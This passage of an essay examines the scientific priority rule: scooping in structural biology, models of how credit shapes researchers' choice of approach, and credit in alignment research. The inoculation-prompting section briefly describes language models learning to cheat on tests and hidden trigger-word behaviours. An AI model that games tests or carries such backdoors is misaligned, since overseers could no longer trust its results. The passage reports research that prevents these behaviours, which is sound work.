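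Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, mostly by X-ray crystallography, which was method 1 in Kitcher's fable. Journals require them to upload each structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publishing it. The archive usually keeps the structure hidden until the paper comes out, two to six months later. If no paper appears within a year, the archive releases the structure anyway, so Hill and Stein could see work that teams had finished but never published.

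### Finding the losers

They counted two teams as racing if both had uploaded a structure of the same protein, or a very similar one, before either structure became public. The team whose structure came out first won, and the other was scooped. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of the field's projects.

In the spring of 2013, for example, teams in Irvine, California, and Leiden in the Netherlands uploaded nearly identical structures one week apart. Leiden had collected its X-ray data seven months before Irvine, but Irvine's structure came out two months earlier. Irvine's paper, in *Science*, received 52 citations in five years, compared with 39 for Leiden's in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*.

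Comparisons like this would exaggerate the effect of losing if better laboratories usually won. Winners were somewhat more likely to come from a top-50 university (28 percent against 22 percent), but the estimates hardly changed when Hill and Stein adjusted for such differences.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture in theoretical computer science that solving a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI released its refutation on October 26, according to *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (The New York Times, 2026). Anthropic (2026) reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that one of its AI models had already found the core algorithm on October 16. Lance Fortnow (2026) writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that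 other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Like other multiple discoveries, this one doesn't by itself show that researchers crowded onto one approach.

### What the runner-up keeps

Winning teams in structural biology published 88 percent of their structures, and losing teams published only 2.6 percentage points fewer. The losers were about 20 percent less likely to publish in a top-ten journal, and they received 21 percent fewer citations over five years. The winner therefore got about 56 percent of the two projects' combined citations, and the loser got 44 percent.

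Most of the loss seems to come from journal editors and reviewers. When both papers appeared in ranked journals, the loser received 16 percent fewer citations, but only 4 percent fewer after Hill and Stein adjusted for the journal. Papers whose structures came out within a month of each other were cited equally, while a loser eight months late received about half as many citations as the winner. Some of that gap may reflect differences between fast and slow teams.

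Losing a race also reduced citations to a scientist's other work by 20 percent over the following years, and by 34 percent for those who had been publishing for seven years or less. These newcomers were also 12 percent less likely to publish anything else in the life sciences in the next five years. The 44 percent share therefore understates what a young scientist can lose. It also leaves out prizes, which may be divided much less evenly than citations.

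The better-known lab has an advantage too, as Rubin and Schneider's simulations suggested. When two labs of similar reputation raced, the winner received 55 percent of their combined citations. A well-known lab that beat a little-known one received 65 percent, but a little-known lab that beat a well-known one received only 46 percent, less than the lab it had beaten.

Structural biologists expect being scooped to be much worse than it is. Hill and Stein asked 822 of them to imagine that another team had scooped them in *Science*. On average, they expected to get 41 citations for every 100 the winner got, but the measured figure is 79. They also put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27 percent. In the archive it was 3 percent, or 8 percent for projects most like the one the survey described. Only 9 percent of the scientists contacted replied, and those who worry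 about being scooped may have been more likely to reply. Respondents may also have been thinking of looser kinds of overlap than two teams solving the same protein.

### If second place pays

These figures are far from winner-takes-all, and that could change how researchers spread out. In the earlier example, two laboratories use the same approach, which has a 0.5 chance of working and works for both if it works for either. One of them considers switching to an unrelated approach. Suppose a laboratory gets 100 units of credit if it is the only one to succeed or if it wins a race, and the runner-up in a race gets some credit without reducing the winner's 100.

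| Credit for the runner-up | Where the figure comes from | The laboratory switches if the new approach's chance of working is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Winner takes all | 0.33 |
| 41 | What the surveyed biologists expected | 0.41 |
| 79 | What Hill and Stein measured | 0.47 |
| 100 | No advantage in being first | 0.50 |

The field would gain from a laboratory switching to a new approach if that approach had any chance of success. But the more credit the runner-up gets, the less a laboratory loses by working on the same approach as its rival. At the runner-up's measured share of credit, competition for credit produces little more variety than if everyone chose the most promising approach.

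People act on what they expect, so an exaggerated fear of being scooped may make them more willing to try something different. Hill and Stein hope their results will reassure scientists, but in this example accurate information would raise the threshold from 0.41 to 0.47, making the laboratory less willing to switch.

But the calculation holds only if the runner-up's citations don't reduce the winner's. If the two laboratories instead split the citations the winner would have received alone, the threshold stays at 0.33 however they split them, because a laboratory that is equally likely to finish first or second can expect half either way. Hill and Stein compare winners and losers of the same races, so their results don't show what the winner would have received without a rival.

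How much a scooped researcher loses may also differ in other fields. A protein's structure has one right answer, so two papers on it are close substitutes. Two economists studying the minimum wage may use different data and methods, so the second to publish may lose less. In pure mathematics the second may lose more, because a second proof of a theorem may add less than a second experiment does.

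Being scooped seems to have pushed some teams away from what the winner had done. Hill and Stein also studied about 1,800 cases in which a team had collected its X-ray data but not yet uploaded a structure when a rival's came out. These teams took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams scooped later. They tended to add more proteins to the paper, and their titles mentioned a protein's function or mechanism more often and its structure less often. The archive doesn't include teams that gave up before uploading anything.

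### The most promising proteins get the hastiest work

In a second study, *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the same archive to find out where rivals gather and how well they work there. To estimate how promising each protein had looked before anyone solved its structure, they predicted how often other papers would cite the one reporting the structure. They based the prediction on facts such as the type of protein, the organism it comes from and the number of papers already written about it. The prediction explains only about 18 percent of the variation in citation rank, so it is a rough measure of promise.

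They also needed to measure how well scientists had done the work, separately from how important it was. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that they wanted to capture the "execution or the credibility of the research." The archive calculates or checks three suitable measures itself, so authors can't inflate them:

- **Resolution:** how fine the detail in the X-ray data is.
- **Fit:** how well the proposed structure matches the roughly 10 percent of the data that the scientist set aside while building it.
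- **Outliers:** how many of the structure's bond angles are implausible, which usually means there is a mistake.

Hill and Stein combined these into one index and compared proteins at the 90th percentile of promise with those at the 10th. They looked at 16,215 structures from ordinary university and company laboratories, each the first of its kind. About 10 percent of the promising proteins were in a race, against 6 percent of the unpromising ones. Scientists finished the promising ones about two and a half months sooner, and the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. (A standard deviation measures how much quality typically varies from one structure to another.)

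Promising proteins might have lower-quality structures because they are harder to solve. Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of the molecule, which strongly predicts quality, but this shrank the difference by only about a tenth. Better evidence comes from structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups care less about priority, and published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories. Quality also fell as promise rose in these groups, but by less than 0.3 standard deviations. Hill and Stein attribute the remaining 0.4 of the difference in other laboratories to competition. The structural-genomics groups also spent slightly longer on promising proteins, while other laboratories spent less time on them.

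A survey experiment supports the same conclusion. Structural biologists who read that a rival was probably working on a similar project said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who read that a rival was unlikely. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks. Scientists in the other fields surveyed, from ecology to social psychology, said they would hurry too.

Later teams often solve the same proteins again and do it better, which recovers about three-quarters of the lost quality. The first improvement takes three years on average to appear. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at $120,000 per structure. The estimate assumes that racing caused all the repeats they count, although scientists may have other reasons to solve a protein again.

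### Whether the rule makes a field more varied

More rivals gathered on the promising proteins, as the economists' models predict, but that doesn't mean there were too many, because an ideal planner would also put more people on the proteins that matter most. Hill and Stein leave the question of whether the clustering was excessive to future research. They studied which problems scientists choose, whereas Kitcher asked which methods they choose. About 90 percent of the structures in the archive come from X-ray crystallography, so it offers little variety of method to study.

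Rivals may gather less in fields where people disagree about what is promising. In the survey, scientists in nearly every field expected more competition on a project likely to reach a top journal, but the difference was largest in structural biology, where they put the chance of a rival at 57 percent for a mid-level journal and 72 percent for a top one. Structural biologists have something close to a map of unsolved problems, and Hill and Stein suggest that promising projects may attract fewer rivals in fields where the problems are less clearly laid out.

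The structural-genomics groups give some evidence of how scientists behave when they care less about priority. They chose less-studied proteins, with an average of 2.2 earlier papers each, compared with 6.7 for other laboratories. Only 3 percent of their structures were in races, compared with 8 percent for other laboratories. But they were assigned to seek variety, so their example shows that a mission can spread researchers out when its goal is to cover new ground and everyone can look up what others have already done. A group that cared little about priority and had no such assignment might still crowd onto the most famous protein.

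Early crystallographers had another way to avoid crowding. Once someone announced that they had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left that protein to them. This custom gave researchers something like ownership of an unsolved problem, which Hopenhayn and Squintani thought research races lacked. It protected whoever had finished the most uncertain stage from being scooped during the slower work that followed. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer, and crystallographers now tend to keep their projects secret.

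A direct test of the priority rule would change the reward while keeping the problem the same. An experimenter could give several groups the same puzzle and the same choice of methods, pay some groups only for the first solution and others for any success by the group, and count how many people tried each method. Neither of Hill and Stein's studies does this, though Hill and Stein mention a 2019 laboratory experiment by Tiokhin and Derex. That experiment tested whether competition leads researchers to use smaller samples, not whether they try different approaches.

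### Credit for results that may be wrong

A field also has to divide its researchers between making new discoveries and checking old ones. Romero accepts that the priority rule may spread researchers efficiently across new projects, but argues that it discourages them from repeating one another's experiments. Researchers can then get credit for false results that others have little reason to check.

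Romero's main example is a 2011 paper by the psychologist Daryl Bem, which seemed to show that people remember words better if they practice them after the memory test. Bem reported nine experiments with more than a thousand participants, and the paper passed four reviewers and two editors at a leading journal. Romero argues that reviewers check an experiment's methods but don't repeat it. A journal can therefore establish someone's priority before anybody knows whether the result can be replicated.

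Hill and Stein's results are a partial answer to this objection, at least in structural biology. A scooped team has unintentionally replicated the winner's work, and it still gets 44 percent of the citations. But it did most of that work before it knew about the winner. Someone who sets out to check a published structure starts much later, and the results on delay suggest she would get a considerably smaller share. Structural biologists do go back to poor structures, but often because they need better ones, for instance to design drugs. A psychologist may have no comparable use for a second version of Bem's experiment.

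Rewarding priority can also make the original results less reliable. In the simulation described in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, this reward leads scientists to use smaller samples over time, which makes the average study less informative. Giving more credit to whoever comes second reduces this effect.

Some journals already do this. *PLOS Biology* considers papers that confirm or extend a recently published study, and *eLife* has said it won't penalize a paper because a similar one came out a few weeks or months earlier. Such policies give scientists less reason to rush and more credit for confirming a result. But if the runner-up's credit is extra, as in the table above, the policies also give a laboratory less reason to try a different approach from its rival's.

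## How credit is given in alignment research

Hill and Stein used the Protein Data Bank to identify teams that had lost a race. Alignment research has no archive like it, so the evidence about who gets credit is patchier. It comes from counts of papers, prizes with public rules, and a few cases where two groups had the same idea at about the same time. This evidence suggests that credit is diffuse in some parts of the field and given much as in other sciences elsewhere.

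### Where results appear

Alignment researchers can submit a new result to a machine learning conference or post it on a preprint server such as arXiv, a company's research blog, or the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field. Many share the same result in several of these places, so adding up the papers and posts from each would count some work two or three times.

The founders of the Alignment Forum chose an informal venue because they thought an online forum could offer faster and more comprehensive peer review. They wrote that twenty years earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal instead.

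Formal publication has nevertheless grown quickly. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by the three main machine learning conferences since 2019. The model labeled 2,328 of them as AI safety, a category that includes alignment but also work such as defending models against malicious inputs. The number of these papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, even though the 2026 count leaves out the last of that year's three conferences.

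Most of the recent papers come from outside the organizations usually associated with AI safety. Of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had a confirmed link to a safety organization, training program or funder on a prepared list. The search probably missed about a tenth of such links, too few to change this conclusion. The other authors presumably need conference papers for the usual reasons in machine learning, such as finishing a doctorate or getting an academic job. Reviewers at these conferences ask what is new in a paper, so an author who comes second with the same result risks rejection.

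Some topics hardly appear at the conferences, with only nine papers counted on AI control (methods for getting useful work safely out of a model that might be misaligned) and five on model organisms (models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in order to study them). Each paper counts under a single topic, so these figures may be too low. The count also leaves out preprints, reports and blog posts, where much of the work on such topics appears.

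A yearly review of technical AI safety research covers more of that informal work. According to its *Methodology* page (2025), the reviewers collected more than 3,000 links from preprint servers, forums and newsletters, and kept 700 or 800. They used only public information, so they missed whatever circulates in shared documents and private chat groups. They also admit that they mostly found work on problems already clear enough to write a paper about.

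Nobody outside the companies can say how much alignment research stays private, but some of it stayed private because researchers had nowhere to publish it. OpenAI started a blog for its alignment researchers in late 2025. One of them wrote in *Announcing* that she had found more safety research at the company than she expected, much of it too short or informal for the main blog. OpenAI's *Hello World*, the first post, describes the blog as a lab notebook for ideas "too early, too narrow, or too fast-moving for a full paper."

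### Who decides that a result is right

Credit for a discovery depends on more than the date on a blog post. *Priority of discovery in the life sciences* (Vale and Hyman, 2016) divides establishing priority into two steps, disclosure and validation. A scientist discloses a discovery by making it public. Her reputation then depends on validation, in which other scientists work out whether the discovery is correct and worth building on, and this can take years.

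They say a disclosure should include all the data with a written interpretation, describe the methods fully enough for others to repeat the work, appear somewhere permanent and widely recognized, and carry a date. A preprint can meet all four conditions. A conference talk usually can't, because it leaves out too much and nobody keeps a permanent record of it. Talks did establish priority several decades ago, when the whole field of molecular biology could fit into one meeting.

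The Alignment Forum resembles one of those early meetings. Posts are dated and stay online, and regular readers know who had an idea first, although authors vary in how much data they include. But authors get this recognition only from people who read the forum. The OpenAI researcher noted that most of her colleagues weren't on LessWrong, the larger forum that shares many of its posts and readers with the Alignment Forum. Vale and Hyman report that biologists similarly feared that rivals who didn't read a preprint wouldn't cite it. Physicists avoid this problem because they check arXiv every morning.

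Validation is the weaker step in alignment. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *An alignment journal coming soon*, call peer review in the field "particularly fragmented" and say that forums can neglect good work when attention follows trends and hype. According to a companion post, *An alignment journal: features and policies* (2026), conference reviewers are rushed and have little reason to try hard, and workshop papers do little for a career because they don't count as formal publications. The post also says that on forums, only the most popular work reliably gets a deep expert review, and the experts get little professional reward for it. Both posts were written to recruit for a new journal, which is a reason to dwell on its competitors' faults, but the complaints are specific and fit the other evidence.

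Some of that evidence comes from *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, in which Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers for references to an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of the main claim, and found none. With so few papers, the true share that have such a reference could be as high as 28 percent, and Navaie did all the coding himself. The test is also hard to pass, because other people usually replicate a result only after the paper is published. Still, nine of the ten papers discussed their own limitations.

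The new journal, Alignment, tries to reward reviewers. It opened for submissions on October 22, 2026, according to *The Alignment Journal* (MacKinlay and colleagues, 2026). The plan was to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper and to publish a summary by one of them with each accepted article, signed if the reviewer agrees. The journal's site already lists papers under review. The journal may do less for replication. A reader asked in the comments on the first announcement whether it would accept repeats of earlier experiments, and a member of the team replied that it had no plans to do so yet.

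### Posting early can be selfish

Alignment researchers who post early and informally may still care a lot about credit. In *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (2017), the philosopher Remco Heesen argues that the priority rule by itself can make self-interested scientists share their findings. ("Communism" here is Merton's word for the norm that findings belong to everyone.) Strevens had argued that sharing required something like a social contract, because a credit-seeker would prefer to hold a result back until she had got every possible publication out of it.

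Heesen works out the mathematics in *The Incentive to Share in the Intermediate Results Game* (2017), a companion report that builds on a model by Siddhartha Banerjee and colleagues. In the game, researchers race through a project in stages, and whoever completes a stage can publish it or keep it secret and start on the next one.

Suppose two equally fast researchers work on a project with two equally hard stages, worth 50 units of credit each. One of them has just finished the first stage. If she publishes, she gets 50 units and has an even chance at the other 50, so she can expect 75 on average. If she keeps quiet, she has an even chance of finishing the second stage before her rival finishes the first and collecting all 100. Otherwise her rival publishes the first stage and takes the credit for it, and she has an even chance at the remaining 50. Keeping quiet therefore earns her 62.5 on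 average, so she does better by publishing.

If the first stage earned only 10 units of credit and the second earned 90, publishing the first stage would be worth 55 units and keeping it secret would be worth 72.5. Heesen proves that for any number of researchers and stages, everyone shares their results as long as early stages earn at least as much credit relative to their difficulty as later ones.

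When early stages earn less than that, the faster researcher has more reason to hide her result. If both stages earn equal credit but the second takes half as long, the faster of two researchers does better by hiding it. If the second stage takes two-thirds as long, she gains from hiding it only if she works more than twice as fast as her rival. In alignment, the fast researchers are probably those at AI companies, who have the most computing power and early access to the best models. They also have reasons for secrecy that the model leaves out, such as protecting commercial information.

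Forum readers give credit for small steps, so Heesen's model would predict that researchers who want credit will post interim results. Researchers who cared only about AI safety would post them too, so the habit doesn't reveal which motive they have. Either way, early posts let researchers see more of what their colleagues are doing. In the example based on Kitcher's chemists, credit-seekers spread out across approaches much better when they could see half the field instead of a quarter of it.

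### When two groups had the same idea

In 2023 two groups published nearly the same method for interpreting the internal activity of language models. Both used sparse autoencoders, small neural networks that rewrite this activity as a combination of many possible features, with only a few active at a time. Researchers hope that a person can understand each feature. Lee Sharkey and two colleagues had posted early results, mostly on artificial data, on the Alignment Forum in December 2022. Hoagy Cunningham, Sharkey and others posted a preprint about language models on September 15, 2023. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published a much longer study on the company's interpretability website 19 days later.

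Under a strict priority rule, Anthropic's team would have received very little credit. But its study probably attracted more attention than the preprint, and later papers commonly cite both. Cunningham's group also did well. A leading conference accepted their paper, and Cunningham joined Anthropic, where he co-authored the 2024 study that applied the method to one of the company's commercial models.

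Steering has a similar history. In May 2023 Alexander Turner and colleagues described in a forum post how to change what a language model writes by adding a chosen set of numbers to its internal activity as it runs. By the time they posted a preprint in August, Kenneth Li and colleagues had posted one on a related way to make models more truthful. In October Andy Zou and colleagues released a broader paper, which called this kind of work "representation engineering" and compared Turner's method with their own. Turner later joined Google DeepMind. Researchers still use both his group's terms and Zou's.

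None of these groups lost much by coming second, or by coming first and then facing a larger competitor. But these cases are well known because every group finished its work and found an audience. A student who dropped her project after seeing a rival's post would not appear among them.

In a 2025 case, two groups had found the same way to keep a language model from picking up bad habits from flawed training data. For example, a model trained on computer programs that cheat by returning exactly the answers a test expects normally learns to cheat. But if the instructions in the training data ask for cheating, the model cheats less when it is later given instructions that don't. A third group was trying something similar at the same time, and a fourth had published a closely related method.

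The first two groups discovered each other too late to merge their projects. They agreed on a name proposed by Daniel Tan's group, "inoculation prompting," and released their papers on the same day. The researcher who announced both papers on a forum, in *Inoculation prompting* (2025), was grateful that everyone had put "a higher priority on object-level impact than personal accreditation." That supports the idea that alignment researchers are motivated by their mission. It also suggests that they valued credit, since there would be no reason to thank them for giving up something they didn't want. On its research blog, Anthropic credits Tan's group with studying the technique at the same time and with naming it.

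Darwin and Wallace had a similar arrangement in 1858, when friends had their papers on natural selection read at the same meeting. Vale and Hyman point out that the theory still became attached mainly to Darwin's name, because he later published far more evidence, and that Wallace accepted this. They think a strict winner-take-all rule is bad for science and often doesn't describe how credit is given.

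The two inoculation papers also overlapped less than their shared idea suggests. Tan's group tested whether the method could prevent several bad traits, including hidden behaviors set off by a trigger word. The other group focused on whether the model still learned the intended skills. Because they tested different things, a second success was worth more here than a second structure of the same protein would be.

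The discussion under the announcement served partly as peer review. Readers worried that a model trained on good data with instructions to misbehave might learn to ignore instructions in general. One of the researchers tested this, found that it happened with one dataset but not another, and updated his paper. Researchers from the two groups also found that their results conflicted on training data that was half good and half bad. Later, in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, other researchers repeated and extended seven of the experiments and asked whether part of the effect comes from training with an unusual prompt, whatever the prompt says. Navaie's test wouldn't count any of this, because the original papers couldn't cite it. Tan's paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, also went through ordinary peer review and appeared at one of the three main conferences in 2026.

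Giving generous credit to whoever comes second weakens the incentive to spread out across approaches. As in the earlier example of two laboratories, if two alignment groups can each expect nearly full credit for the same technique, neither has much reason to try a different one. Credit for joining a popular topic also weakens this incentive, but in that case each group gains from the presence of the others.

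### Jobs, fellowships and grants

Cunningham's job at Anthropic was probably worth more to him than a few extra citations. There is little public evidence about how much AI companies value being first when they hire. His case fits either a reward for being first or a reward for showing that one can do the work, and the two have different effects. Someone who needs to show competence may do as well with a careful second paper on a famous method as with the first paper on an obscure one, because more employers will know enough to judge the famous method.

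Fellowships could strengthen this effect. In the conference count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, MATS led the most papers, with 48, slightly more than the research institute Mila or Google DeepMind. MATS is a fellowship program that pairs newcomers with established researchers. Fellows have a few months to produce something and often work on a topic close to their mentor's. If successful fellows become mentors, topics could spread much as in O'Connor's model, where labs that earn credit train the founders of new labs.

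Grants work differently because a funder pays before anyone has the result. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has awarded a first round of 60 alignment grants through the Alignment Project. A funder like this can support a neglected approach even if researchers would get little credit for succeeding at it.

### Paying for new ideas

A prize can reward originality more directly, and alignment researchers have tried several. The AI Alignment Prize ran for four rounds from 2017 to 2019 and received 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries, according to the Alignment Forum's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* page. The page lists the prize's lack of prestige as one of the things that held it back.

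In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran a larger contest on a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and a thief steals it after tampering with the camera so that the picture still shows the diamond. The AI may know that the diamond is gone. The problem is how to train the AI to report what it knows rather than what a person looking at the picture would believe.

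The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022) promised at least $5,000 for any proposed training method that survived every counterexample the Center had described so far. It offered $50,000 for a proposal the Center hadn't considered that either looked promising enough or would take a new idea to defeat. The rules contained a version of the priority rule. If several people sent in similar ideas, the Center might publish the idea with a counterexample, and later entries would then have to overcome that counterexample too. But the Center also wanted to help people learn about the problem, so it did not require every winning idea to be new to it.

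The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals for its ELK prize and paid out $274,000 (*ELK prize results*, 2022). It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, but nobody won the $50,000 prize. Most entries explored approaches the Center had already thought of, and it admitted that it had "underestimated how much convergence there would be."

Many winners also converged on one strategy. The Center listed 29 winning entries under six strategies, and 16 of them proposed rewarding the AI for giving answers that a second AI would find useful. The rules help explain this, because a qualifying proposal earned at least $5,000 however many others resembled it, unless the Center had already published a counterexample. Entrants also submitted their proposals privately, so they couldn't see which strategies were popular.

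Originality did pay in at least one case. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022) shows that Sam Marks received $20,000, twice the next largest award in that round, and lists no other winner under his strategy. But to aim for such a bonus, an entrant had to guess what the Center and the other entrants had missed.

David Dalrymple, one winner of an earlier prize for work on the same problem, estimated that he would have been about half as likely to have his idea if he hadn't read a comment by Scott Viteri. He suggested giving Viteri a quarter of the money. The figure comes from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that pays each person their average marginal contribution over every order in which the group could have formed. Viteri adds nothing if he comes first and raises the chance of the idea from a half to one if he comes second, so his average contribution is a quarter. This unusually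 precise division is close to Strevens's imaginary scheme Marge, and shows that several people can share credit without it becoming vague.

It is hard to find a line of research that grew directly out of the winning proposals. Later in 2022 the Alignment Research Center published a paper on a different idea, formalizing the assumption that quantities are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. The center described this idea as central to its approach to ELK. The contest may have helped the people who entered more than it advanced research ideas. Cunningham, one of the 16 who chose the popular strategy, led the sparse autoencoder preprint the following year.

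### Credit for joining in

When credit is diffuse, a researcher can get more attention by working on a crowded topic than on an empty one. A hypothetical extension of Kitcher's example shows how large this advantage would have to be to cancel the incentive to spread out that comes from competing for a prize.

Take the hundred chemists again, with ceilings of 0.5 for method 1 and 0.3 for method 2, and only one method able to work. Let d be the weight that the profession gives to taking part in a topic, and let each chemist's reward be

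(1 − d) × average share + d × 0.01 × fraction of the field on her method.

The factor of 0.01 means that if everyone works on one method, their credit for taking part adds up to one prize before weighting. When d is zero, only the prize matters.

| Weight on taking part, d | On method 1 | On method 2 | Field's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 34 | 0.727 |
| 0.2 | 71 | 29 | 0.715 |
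| 0.4 | 85 | 15 | 0.651 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 0.497 |

When d, the weight on taking part, is 0.5, someone in a crowd of a hundred gets 0.0075 by staying and would get 0.0074 by being the first to leave, so she stays. The crowd becomes stable once d reaches about 0.49, but the field's chance of success starts to fall well before that. Raising d from 0 to 0.2 lowers that chance by about one percentage point, and raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers it by more than six. Once d passes about 0.68, the chemists would stay on method 2 if they had all started there, even though method 1 is better.

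These thresholds depend on the size of the credit for taking part. If that credit were half as large, the crowd on method 1 would become stable at a d of about 0.66 instead of 0.49. The example also assumes that attention rises in proportion to the number of people on a topic, but each newcomer to a very crowded topic might get fewer readers.

Nobody has measured d for alignment research, and it probably varies widely within the field. It should be fairly low for a doctoral student who must persuade conference reviewers that her result is new. It may be much higher for someone who depends on forum readers, or who wants a job on a team hiring for one popular method. Comparing the citations and job offers that follow similar work on large and small topics would give a rough estimate.

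## Mission motives, funders and who works on what in alignment

Researchers who don't care about credit have no reason to join a busy topic for the attention, but they also lack the credit-seeker's reason to leave a crowded one. Mission motivation might still spread them out, depending on what they ask themselves when they pick a project.

### Two ways to serve a mission

Suppose Kitcher's hundred chemists care only that somebody finds the structure. A best-bet researcher joins the method most likely to succeed. If all hundred do that, they all use method 1, and the field's chance of success is 0.497. A gap-filler joins the method where one more person would add most. A hundred gap-fillers settle at the best split, with 55 on method 1 and 45 on method 2, and the field's chance of success is 0.736. Both kinds of chemist could truthfully say that they chose their method for the good of the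 field.

Gap-fillers are the people Kitcher called altruistically rational. He thought such a scientist should agree in advance that she might be the one to pursue an inferior theory.

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, usually reason like gap-fillers. They often compare problems by importance, by tractability (how much progress extra work brings) and by neglectedness (how little work is already going into them). Kitcher's first return function contains something close to all three. One more person on a method adds roughly

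P × k × e^(−kn)

to its chance of success. P is the method's ceiling, k is how quickly it responds to labor, and e^(−kn) is the share of the gap that the n people already there have left open. Neglect alone is a poor reason to join, because a method may be empty only because its ceiling is close to zero.

Gap-fillers also leave a crowded method when the other one needs a critical mass, whereas credit-seekers would stay. But gap-fillers can overshoot. If a hundred of them on method 1 hear on the same day that nobody is using method 2, and all switch at once, the field's chance of success falls from 0.497 to 0.298. Taking turns would prevent this. So would having each of them flip a fair coin, which would give an average chance of 0.732, slightly better than the 0.727 that credit-seekers reach. But the coin works only because the best split between the two methods is about even. If the gap-fillers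 chose at random among ten methods, eight of them worthless, the average would be 0.31.

Real fields have a mixture of motives, and the value of a few gap-fillers depends on what everyone else wants.

| Gap-fillers among the hundred | Field's chance if the rest take the best bet | Field's chance if the rest compete for credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.497 | 0.727 |
| 10 | 0.612 | 0.727 |
| 20 | 0.680 | 0.727 |
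| 34 | 0.727 | 0.727 |
| 45 | 0.736 | 0.736 |

If the other researchers all choose the most promising method, ten gap-fillers recover almost half of what the field was losing. But the first 34 gap-fillers make no difference if the others compete for credit. Each gap-filler who joins method 2 lowers the average share of credit there, so a credit-seeker who would have used method 2 chooses method 1 instead, and the split stays at 66 and 34. If alignment researchers lack an incentive to spread out across methods, a few gap-fillers could therefore do far more good in alignment than in a field where researchers race for credit.

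### How many people work on each approach

Researchers who want to fill gaps have to know where others are working. The most complete public count for alignment is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which sorts the field's work into about 70 research agendas and estimates the number of full-time researchers on most of them.

| Agenda | What its researchers do | Estimated full-time researchers |
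|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust a model's behavior through further training | more than 500 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out the algorithms inside a trained model | 100 to 200 |
| Sparse coding | Break a model's internal activity into readable features | 50 to 100 |
| Control | Get useful work safely from a model that may be misaligned | 5 to 50 |
| Natural abstractions | Develop a theory of how minds form concepts | 1 to 10 |
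| Scientist AI | Build AI that predicts and explains but doesn't act | 1 to 10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents and of their alignment | 3 |

The eight theoretical agendas with estimates have between 14 and 73 people working on them in total. Even 73 is below the lowest estimate for reverse engineering alone.

These numbers are rough. Arb spent only about two hours on each entry, and several of the ranges span a factor of ten. According to the review's *Methodology* page, the same people can appear under more than one agenda, so adding up the estimates counts some of them twice. Some entries also contained mistakes. In the comments on the original post, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025), someone from the company AE Studio reported that a language model seemed to have invented the titles of the company's three works listed under the agenda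 "Neglected Approaches," although the links were correct.

Errors of that size wouldn't eliminate the imbalance, but a large imbalance isn't necessarily herding. With Kitcher's first return function, and the same k for two rival approaches, the best split puts (ln P1 − ln P2) / k more people on the more promising one, where P1 and P2 are how promising the approaches are and k is roughly the share of the remaining gap that each new person closes. Iterative alignment has about 497 more people than the learning-theoretic agenda. If each new person closes about 5 percent of the gap, as in Kitcher's example with invented numbers, that difference would be right only if iterative alignment were some 60 billion times as promising. At 1 percent, it would have to be 144 times as promising, and at half a percent, only 12 times.

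A reasonable person could believe the last of those ratios. Nobody has measured k for any alignment agenda, so we can't tell from the headcounts whether too many people work on iterative alignment. The comparison also depends on how Arb divided the field into agendas. Iterative alignment covers many techniques that could fail separately, and someone who split it into twenty agendas would find much less crowding in each.

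### Whether experts agree on what is promising

Anyone trying to fill gaps also has to judge how promising each approach is. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much experienced researchers agree about individual project proposals, which are much smaller than whole approaches. They were building a test of AI models' research judgment and needed human answers to compare with the models' answers.

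Baig and colleagues had an AI model write 135 proposals for 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in the field, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored the proposals for each question, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher preferred the same proposal as the two people in the other pair.

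Before the discussions, the researchers agreed 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. Afterward they agreed 49 percent of the time. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when a researcher had discussed the proposals and also reported strong confidence. In those cases it was 68 percent, but they made up fewer than one in five comparisons.

The test uses 92 pairs of proposals. A pair qualified only if a researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these expert labels on 77 percent of the pairs. The estimate combines scores from different people because often no other researcher had scored both proposals. On the 50 pairs where someone had, agreement was 83 percent. Both figures come from pairs in which an expert already considered one proposal much better, so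 they provide little evidence about agreement on close calls.

Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17 percent of cases, one of them had misread the proposal. In 23 percent, they had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would carry over to new situations. In another 21 percent, they weighted or combined importance, tractability and novelty differently. Effective altruists who compare problems by similar criteria could disagree for the same reason, even if they knew how many people worked on each problem.

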